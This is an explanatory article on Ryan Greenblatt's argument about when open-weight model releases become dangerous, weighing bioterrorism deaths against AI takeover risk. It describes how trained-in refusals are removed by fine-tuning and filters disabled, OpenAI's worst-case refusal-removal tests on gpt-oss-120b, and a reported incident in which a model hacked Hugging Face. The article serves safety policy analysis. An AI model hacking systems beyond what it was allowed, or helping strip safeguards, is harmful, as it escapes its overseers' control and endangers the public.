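# Ryan Greenblatt on when open-weight model releases become dangerous

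## What did Greenblatt claim, and what prompted him?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run, modify and copy. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether developers should keep publishing weights once models can help someone make a biological weapon. On 9 June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt published an argument that releasing models this capable would probably do more good than harm, even though it would kill a large number of people in expectation (the average of the possible death tolls, weighted by probability).

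Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and security. Redwood focuses on the risk that powerful AI systems will deliberately act against their developers and human institutions. His conclusion rests much more on that risk than on terrorism.

Greenblatt (2025) wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* in response to the AI company Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 the previous month. Anthropic had admitted that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help amateurs make such weapons. It kept the weights on its own servers and put extra safeguards around them. Greenblatt asked what would happen if another company published the weights of an equally capable model.

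### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Weights are the numbers that a model uses to turn an input into an output. If a developer keeps them private, users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and it runs on machines that the developer or a host controls. Publishing the weights gives people the model itself, but usually not the training code or the data, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats "open-weight" as a more accurate label than "open source" for most public releases.

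The first safeguard an open-weight release removes is monitoring. Every request to a closed-weight model passes through a company's servers, so the company can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. No company can do this when people run a model on their own computers.

Refusal comes in two layers. Developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and many also run separate filters that scan what goes in and what comes out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish the filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can easily switch them off. The trained-in refusals are not much harder to remove. A user can do it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a bit further on new examples, and people have already done this to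 thousands of open-weight text models. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so the most a defence can do is make this take more work. Users also find jailbreaks for closed models, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions. But the company serving the model has some chance of noticing a jailbreak, and it can patch the one copy that everybody uses.

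The freedom to modify models also provides most of the benefits of open weights. Small developers can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, users can keep sensitive data on their own devices, and outside researchers can study a model's internals. Greenblatt's case for release relies heavily on the value of this outside research.

Open-weight models are also harder to recall. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights and more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI has no comparable way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this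 a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody else kept.

### Claude Opus 4 and the amateur-uplift threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules that ties safeguards to what its models can do. One of its thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, though in practice the worry is mostly about biology. In the 2025 version, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. "Amateur-uplift threshold" is a fair short name for it, since "uplift" is the field's word for how much more a person can do with a model than with, say, a search engine.

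A model over the threshold had to have the safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which cover security and deployment. The security safeguards are meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the weights, and they include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. The deployment safeguards, described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), center on "constitutional classifiers", additional language models that scan inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful material, at first only material on biological weapons. Slower monitoring afterwards is meant to catch what the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets past the whole system, and then trains the classifiers against it.

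Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to have these protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company must apply the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 got the protections under the second condition. It did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks that Anthropic uses as stand-ins for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved only modestly, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

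So "could not rule out" describes the state of the evidence. A company might say it of a model it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of being over the threshold, or of one it thinks is probably over. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." He did have some evidence that it was, because in trials graded by biosecurity experts, novices planning a weapon did significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. Even so, Anthropic reserved the right to lower the protections again if further testing showed the model didn't need them.

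In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It had not made such a finding about Opus 4.

The deployment half of ASL-3 is the difficult part for open weights. The classifiers sit outside the model, the monitoring depends on the company seeing the traffic, and the patches only work if everyone uses the same served copy. A company that publishes the weights of a model at this level cannot provide any of these safeguards, however much it spends.

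### What the virology test measured

Greenblatt based his suspicion that other companies' models were in the same position largely on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety had published that spring. It has 322 questions, many with images, about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. The writers aimed to test practical knowledge that nobody can simply look up. In the format that SecureBio recommends, a model has to pick every correct statement from a list and none of the incorrect ones, so guessing produces a very low score.

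Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when the test's makers compared it with each of them on questions from that person's field. Models have improved since these 2025 results. SecureBio (2026) measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, better than every expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 54% for a later OpenAI model.

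According to Ho and Berg (2025), a score like that is weaker evidence than one might expect of what an amateur with bad intentions could do with the model. The research group Epoch AI published their review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, four days after Greenblatt's essay, and Greenblatt was among those who gave feedback on it. They rate the VCT well above the other common biology benchmarks because it is hard and tests practical virology. But they think that a model that does badly on any such test probably adds little risk, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous, because real projects are messier than exam questions.

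The tests' biggest omission is manual skill. Virologists learn some things only by doing the work, and neither a written test nor a trial in which novices write plans can show whether a model makes up for an amateur's lack of that experience. Ho and Berg also note that the tests barely address access to a suitable laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They don't think either point proves the sceptics right. Experts on synthetic viruses do not single out manual skill as the main bottleneck, plenty of practical knowledge is not manual, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they can overstate a model's usefulness if the task is easy and the laboratory is already equipped, or understate it if the study is short and the volunteers are only half-motivated.

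Companies' private tests might have filled the gap, but outsiders can rarely tell what those tests measured. In Anthropic's trial of weapons-acquisition planning, for example, the published threshold for significant additional risk seemed to be five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and the documentation did not make clear whether a score above 100% was possible. Anthropic still reported more than anyone else. Of the eight companies that Ho and Berg examined, four had published nothing about whether they had tested for biological risk, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important developers of open-weight models.

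They concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in activating ASL-3. Both conclusions follow from the burden of proof, because the tests made the danger plausible but were too limited to rule it out.

### The 35% estimate

In a short companion note published at about the same time as the main essay, Greenblatt argued that three models already on the market without ASL-3-style safeguards (o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 4) were plausibly over the relevant thresholds in their makers' policies. Those thresholds are close to one another, and Ho and Berg match Anthropic's to OpenAI's "High" level and to the first of Google DeepMind's. Greenblatt put the chance that a well-elicited o3, meaning one set up by a skilled user to show its full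 ability, was over the threshold at perhaps 35%, which he called plausible but not likely. He added that he wasn't an expert in some of the relevant fields and that much of his understanding was second-hand.

The 35% is Greenblatt's judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. He bases it on these models beating expert virologists on the VCT and on the lack of a public test that would clear them. If Ho and Berg are right about the asymmetry, the VCT result is weak evidence on its own, and the estimate depends heavily on the lack of such a test. The closest was Anthropic's planning trial, which Anthropic had used to clear Sonnet 4. Greenblatt thought the public details were too thin to support that use, and there was no sign that anyone had run the trial on o3 or Gemini. Someone who believes that manual skill is the real obstacle for amateurs should presumably give an estimate below 35%.

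He wanted companies to state their uncertainty in specific terms, ideally as numbers. He also wanted outside experts with no conflict of interest to audit the decision and say publicly what they thought of it. Companies could instead publish far more about their tests, but he understood that they feared giving useful information to attackers. And if a company thought that going ahead without safeguards was justified despite the expected deaths, he wanted it to say so and explain why. Readers of the note doubted this last request in particular. One could not imagine a legal department approving such a statement, and another thought that announcing the danger might encourage people to try.

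The main essay is about what follows once open-weight models cross the danger threshold, so it does not depend on o3 having crossed it. In mid-2025, open-weight models looked close to that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent general benchmarks. If virology skill follows the general trend, an open-weight equivalent of o3 was due by about spring 2026.

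### The argument in outline

Greenblatt's position has four steps:

1. Open-weight models over the amateur-uplift threshold would cause many deaths, perhaps 100,000 a year in expectation.
2. Their release would also reduce larger risks that come later, chiefly loss of control, in which very capable AI systems act against human wishes and end human influence over the future. He thinks this benefit is probably bigger than the cost.
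3. Because the cost in lives is large and the benefit uncertain, he would not campaign for release at this level. People whose main concern is the larger risks should not campaign against it either.
4. At higher levels of capability, for instance once models can significantly speed up AI research, release would do net harm.

Without the second step, Greenblatt says, releases at this level look net-harmful, because he doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are large enough to outweigh the deaths. The third step is easy to misread, and he warns readers not to take the essay as an endorsement of releasing these models. By advocacy he means activities such as lobbying, writing op-eds or organising a company's employees, not just saying that one thinks a release is bad.

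Greenblatt says he wrote the essay to inform people, especially those who work on loss of control, to make poorly targeted advocacy less likely, and to put his views on the public record. He recognized that an essay about AI-assisted bioterrorism might bring the idea to the attention of someone inclined to try it. He decided that public discussion was worth that risk, but added that this was not totally obvious.

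## How many deaths did he expect, and does the estimate hold up?

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year comes mostly from a small chance of a very large disaster, so in most years the extra deaths would be close to zero. He thinks open-weight models over the amateur-uplift threshold would add somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people.

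In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* he compares open release with a world where nobody has released such a capable open-weight model and closed-weight models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The 100,000 expected deaths are therefore the total added by having any such open models available. A second release would presumably add far fewer than the first, because attackers could already use the first model. Open models would also add fewer deaths if closed models had weak safeguards, since attackers could use those instead. In mid-2025, o3 and other unprotected closed models were already on the market, so the real alternative to open release was probably worse than the one in his comparison.

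### Getting from 0.1% to 100,000

A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths, not the 100,000 he estimates. To reach 100,000 with pandemics the size of COVID-19, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 points, which is hard to describe as "somewhat more than 0.1%". If the chance rose by only 0.1 points, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people.

Greenblatt's explanation is that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning rare extreme events are so large that they make up much of the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten AI-assisted pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 730 million. The typical pandemic would still be the size of COVID-19, but the average would be 100 million deaths.

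He also worries that one heavily publicized attack might inspire others, as he thinks has happened with mass shootings in the United States. Attacks would then cluster, and the expected number would be higher than the chance of a first attack suggests. He doesn't put a number on the tail or on imitation, so 100,000 is a judgement that the arithmetic only roughly supports. One reader thought 0.1% seemed too low and asked how he had arrived at it. The essay doesn't derive the figure, though Greenblatt says that it depends a lot on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and that he understands experts in the field to have similar estimates.

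### The cost in money

Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to cover the wider economic damage of a pandemic as well as the lives. At 100,000 deaths a year, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so open weights would have to raise output by roughly 0.1% to 1% to offset this loss.

He is sceptical that they would. In his comparison, people can still use the same model through a company's servers and get most of its economic value that way. The 0.1% to 1% therefore has to come from what openness adds, such as private use and customisation. He doesn't estimate what those are worth, and it isn't obvious that they would fall short of 0.1%. The threshold also depends on the death toll. At 10,000 deaths a year, it would drop to between 0.01% and 0.1% of world output, which ordinary benefits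 might well exceed.

### What experts forecast

Another reader compared Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths with the historical toll of epidemics and pandemics. The reader estimated that these killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. For the 2025 population, that is about 2.36 million deaths a year, so Greenblatt's figure would add 4.24%. The reader had little idea whether that was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys but thought they weren't public yet.

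The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a large survey published the next month, summarises forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. LLM stands for large language model. The institute asked both groups for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached each of thirteen levels of capability, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

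The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the VCT, a virology troubleshooting test. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by similar amounts. The institute says the superforecasters' results were similar. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 already had.

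A 1.2-point increase produces 100,000 expected deaths if the average event kills about 8.3 million people. That average is less than a third of the COVID-19 toll, so Greenblatt's estimate looks fairly moderate by this measure.

But the 1.2 points cover the effect of AI however companies release it, while Greenblatt's figure covers only the effect of open weights. The survey's questions about safeguards come closer to his comparison. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if the most advanced models had to have closed weights and protections against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. For this 0.85-point drop to account for Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths, the average event would have to kill about 12 million people. Some of the drop comes from DNA screening, though, which could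 happen whether or not anyone publishes weights. If closed weights and jailbreak protections accounted for half of it, the average event would have to kill about 24 million people, which is close to the toll of COVID-19.

The experts may also have been more worried than their colleagues. The institute recruited some of them from workshops on AI and biosecurity and from biosecurity think tanks, where people who take the threat seriously are probably overrepresented.

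### How many people would try?

The most direct objection to the 0.1% is that terrorists rarely try to do as much damage as possible. A reader noted that the security writer Bruce Schneier's "movie plots" contest had collected many ideas for doing great damage cheaply without biology, and that real terrorists don't carry them out. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially. But he found it hard to be confident that there wouldn't be a few slightly competent attempts, and he thought a few were enough to justify probabilities as low as his.

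Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to count these people. The report, from the AI policy organisation GovAI, covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. Righetti multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money;
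2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
3. the share of those who could also get the materials and avoid detection;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that a release starts an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths;
6. the average number of deaths if it does.

He then raises some of these to account for AI. In his main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make an influenza virus and helps attackers with planning. In a worse scenario, AI or other tools also help identify more dangerous viruses. Neither scenario includes safeguards.

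| | No AI help | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps identify viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People capable of making a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| 90% range for deaths per year | 146 to 35,000 | 1,000 to 305,000 | 4,000 to 985,000 |

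The fourth quantity, how many people would try, is among the weakest. Righetti's starting guess for people with science and engineering degrees is 0.03 attempts per million people per year, and he makes it ten times higher for those with doctorates in laboratory biology. One database records 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, perhaps because a contagious disease would also kill their own side. But someone acting alone has fewer allies to worry about, and some people with doomsday or anti-human ideologies would welcome indiscriminate killing.

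Public records may also miss most attempts. Reports suggest about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such intentions. A gap that size for epidemic weapons would matter more than most of the model's other uncertainties.

Righetti's results support Greenblatt's worry about imitation. If AI only raises the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates to 10%, the typical estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If one in a million of these graduates tries each year but AI gives no extra help, it stays below 33,000. With both changes, it exceeds 100,000. One attempt per million is about 17 times the rate in Righetti's main scenario, so this would take a large shift in what terrorists want to do. Such shifts do happen, as when jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than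 five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, with people unconnected to any group carrying out half of them. But COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or ISIS.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the main scenario was 8,000 deaths a year, with a range from 550 to 250,000. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their estimates aren't independent confirmation.

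### Is 14,000 really lower than 100,000?

Righetti's 14,000 and Greenblatt's much higher estimate measure different things. Greenblatt's is an average over all the possibilities, including the worst cases. Righetti calls his figure expected deaths, but it appears to be a median, the middle result from many runs of the model with different assumptions. The table supports this indirectly, since a 1.05% chance of 2.5 million deaths would give about 26,000 expected deaths, not 14,000.

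A few runs with very high death tolls can raise the average far above the median. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities this uncertain, a median of 14,000 and a 90% range up to 305,000 imply an average of very roughly 60,000 deaths a year. Subtracting the deaths expected without AI leaves about 50,000, half of Greenblatt's number. This estimate excludes terrorist organisations and states, but it also assumes no safeguards on any model, so some of those deaths would occur without open weights.

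Most of the remaining disagreement is about the size of an epidemic. Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths is a twelfth of the COVID-19 toll, partly because he counts much smaller outbreaks. He based it on research into past pandemics, where most of the averages he compared were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per event. Leaving out events that kill more than 100 million people cuts that range to 0.4–1.1 million. The historical record is therefore heavy-tailed, as Greenblatt says. But the forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics that large were far less likely than the record of natural ones implies. If they are right, Greenblatt has to rely more on frequent attacks and less on enormous ones.

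Taken together, this work makes 100,000 a defensible number towards the upper end. An estimate of 20,000 would be about as easy to defend.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

All these estimates assume that the models help amateurs a great deal. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Righetti was one of the study's two senior authors.

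The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, the generation that prompted Greenblatt's essay. They ran without safety classifiers, which made them more like open-weight models. The participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher and no written procedures. Their tasks used harmless materials to imitate steps in making a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

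The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and they tended to get further through the other procedures even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

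The participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went on, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, the only task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or combine the steps into a single project. But they had only eight weeks to work and four hours of training in how to use the models, and a determined attacker could spend longer on each. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

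Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people usually learn from a teacher. Their example was a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial gives them some support, because over half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to depend on tacit knowledge. But nearly everyone failed the later tasks.

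The trial is evidence about whether the models of mid-2025 had crossed Greenblatt's threshold, but it provides much less evidence about how many people would die once models do cross it. Righetti's main scenario requires AI to add ten percentage points to the success rate for making a virus from start to finish. At the top of the plausible range that Hong and colleagues give for the core tasks, the gain would be about nine points, and those tasks were easier than the full job. Open-weight models of that generation would therefore probably have caused far fewer than 100,000 expected deaths a year, and a 35% chance that o3 was over the threshold looks a little high.

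The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, while virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%.

The result only slightly changed the forecasters' view of the overall danger. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate, which covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters disagreed widely, however. In the first round, the middle half of their estimates spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

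The 0.3% is well below what the institute's earlier study predicted. Forecasters in that study expected the risk to rise to 1.5% once an AI matched the best virologists on the VCT, and o3 had already done so by the time of the new survey. The two studies used different forecasters and did not define an outbreak in exactly the same way, but people seem to expect a test result to alarm them more than it eventually does. The conditional forecasts in the new survey were also lower. The median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. With that increase of 0.4 percentage points, 100,000 expected deaths would require the average event to kill 25 million people.

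There doesn't seem to be a published repeat of the trial with newer models. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat would find, and the median forecast was that 7% of people using AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Progress that slow would put the 100,000 deaths some years away. But most forecasters in the earlier study had also expected that AI wouldn't match the best virologists on the VCT until after 2030.

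## Why did he think release could still be worth it?

Greenblatt accepts perhaps 100,000 deaths a year from release because he thinks later AI systems could kill billions of people and that open weights make this slightly less likely. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he estimates a roughly 30% chance of AI takeover. Averaging over good and bad outcomes, he expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity.

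He thinks open weights help partly by making safety research easier outside the AI companies. A researcher who has the weights can train the model further in any way, use a version that doesn't refuse requests, and record what happens inside the model as it works. For example, someone testing a method for catching deceptive models may first need to train a model to deceive, which a company might not allow on its servers.

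The other benefit he claims is public awareness of what AI can do and how it could go wrong. He thinks this awareness would also help against other large dangers, such as a group of people using AI to carry out a coup.

But outside researchers can also use open models to make AI more capable in general, which Greenblatt considers probably bad on balance. More speculatively, he mentions that open models might slow progress by taking revenue from the biggest AI companies, which could then attract less investment.

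Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much any of this changes the risk of takeover, which is the most important number in his argument. He says the answer depends on tricky quantitative questions and that he won't justify it fully. He says he probably wouldn't think the deaths were worth it if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks reasonably well. He also says the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models.

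### How small a benefit would be enough?

Greenblatt doesn't calculate a break-even point, but his figures are enough to do so. A 20% risk to 8.2 billion people is 1.64 billion expected deaths. To save 100,000 of those lives, open release would have to cut the risk by about one part in 16,000, from 20% to 19.999%.

The required cut is larger for someone who is less worried about AI. If AI would kill 0.1% of humanity on average, that is 8.2 million expected deaths, and release would have to prevent more than 1% of them. The death toll from release also grows with time, because 100,000 is a yearly figure. The table gives the proportional cut needed for different death tolls. The bottom row covers five years at Greenblatt's rate.

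| Deaths caused by open release | AI would kill 20% of people on average | AI would kill 1% | AI would kill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.006% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 500,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 6% |

So for someone who shares Greenblatt's premises, whether open weights make takeover more or less likely matters far more than whether the right death toll is 100,000 or 20,000. By the same calculation, if release instead raised the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, it would cause 100,000 expected deaths on top of those from terrorism.

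He doesn't have to be sure of the direction. Suppose there is a 55% chance that release cuts the risk by some amount and a 45% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The average effect is a cut of one-tenth of that amount, so the amount would have to be about one part in 1,600 for release to be worth it. That is still small, but nobody can measure an effect of that size, and people could justify many harmful things by claiming a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. The calculation shows that Greenblatt's conclusion could easily be right given his premises, but it isn't evidence that release has the effect he hopes for.

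One reader of the essay suggested two ways open release might have the opposite effect. COVID-19 seemed to make societies worse at thinking and quicker to overreact, so a surge in bioterrorism might damage human judgement just when people needed to make good decisions about AI. Open release would also give near-frontier models to more actors. North Korea, for instance, probably can't build such a model from scratch but might be able to retrain one. Either effect could cancel a very small benefit.

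### Do safety researchers use the largest open models?

Another reader thought Greenblatt had overestimated the research benefit. The reader found that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and had worked instead with much smaller models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If so, companies could preserve most of the benefit by publishing good small models and keeping the largest ones closed. Small models would also become dangerous somewhat later, and developers could remove biology from these models' training data at less commercial cost.

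Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. He saw a substantial chance that further open models would basically not matter, and some chance that they would be very important. He also pointed out that researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. He expected them to move to somewhat bigger models, which he said could be pretty close to the frontier.

The best survey of how researchers use open models partly supports both of them. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined papers from 2019 to 2024 and found 258 that used open models in ways that required the weights, the kind of use Greenblatt's argument depends on. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models or see a little of what happens inside them,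 but Miller and colleagues found this access generally very limited.

Most of the open models in the survey had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, as the sceptical reader would expect. But the survey covered all kinds of research, not just safety, and ended before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Casper and colleagues credit R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model, and cite two examples. This is some evidence that safety researchers used R1, but not that it had a large effect on the field.

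The line between small models and frontier models has also become less clear. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b comes close to the company's closed o4-mini on standard benchmarks and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. A small research group can afford such a processor, but a terrorist might be able to as well, so the reader's hope that cheap models would stay safe for longer looks weaker too.

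Companies could also let researchers study a model's internals without putting the weights online. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits the researcher Neil Chowdhury with a recent version of this idea. Mowshowitz thinks it can be a better trade-off than open release, although the weights might still leak, as they did when Meta gave many people download links to its first Llama model. Miller and colleagues note that companies could in theory offer much more access through their own servers, but have commercial reasons not to. While those reasons remain, Greenblatt can fairly count the research as a benefit of open weights. The argument is weaker for a company that could provide the access itself but chooses not to.

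It is harder to credit open weights with raising public awareness, since people can see what a closed model does by using it. One of the incidents that alarmed Congress in the summer of 2026 involved a model OpenAI still controlled. The model had hacked the hosting site Hugging Face, and OpenAI then deactivated it permanently. Two House members introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models.

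### The release of gpt-oss-120b

Two months after Greenblatt's essay, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, giving him a real case to judge. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers had tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing dangerous requests. Afterward, it almost never refused them and had lost little ability. They also trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and did similar work on hacking.

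They compared the retrained model with OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open model already came close to gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model hadn't reached High.

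OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, and found no substantial effect.

The reassurance depends heavily on o3. OpenAI had classified o3 as below High, so a model that was no better should be below High too. But Greenblatt thought there was a 35% chance that o3 had in fact reached High. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One of the most urgent was to set out clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds in advance, but wouldn't say what they were or how it had chosen them. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve what it published, and its review didn't cover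 whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. If every company may release a model slightly better than the last one, the best open model can become very dangerous without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should consider total risk as well as added risk. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls the approach a moving target without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

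In a short post on the model's biology results, Greenblatt thought it 25% likely that the model had met the High threshold, and he didn't accept that OpenAI's tests ruled this out. He expected the release to cause about 2,000 additional deaths but still thought it would save lives in the long run, and he tentatively supported it. He wrote that Redwood and similar organisations would probably find the model useful for their research. But the expected deaths made him reluctant to endorse the release, especially strongly.

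He doesn't explain how he got from 100,000 deaths to 2,000, or say what period the 2,000 covers. A 25% chance that the model is over the threshold would reduce the 100,000 to 25,000. The rest of the reduction presumably comes from the other open models attackers could use instead, since he says the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only company releasing open models. If the release causes 2,000 deaths and AI kills 20% of people on average, the release would break even by cutting the risk from AI by one part in 820,000.

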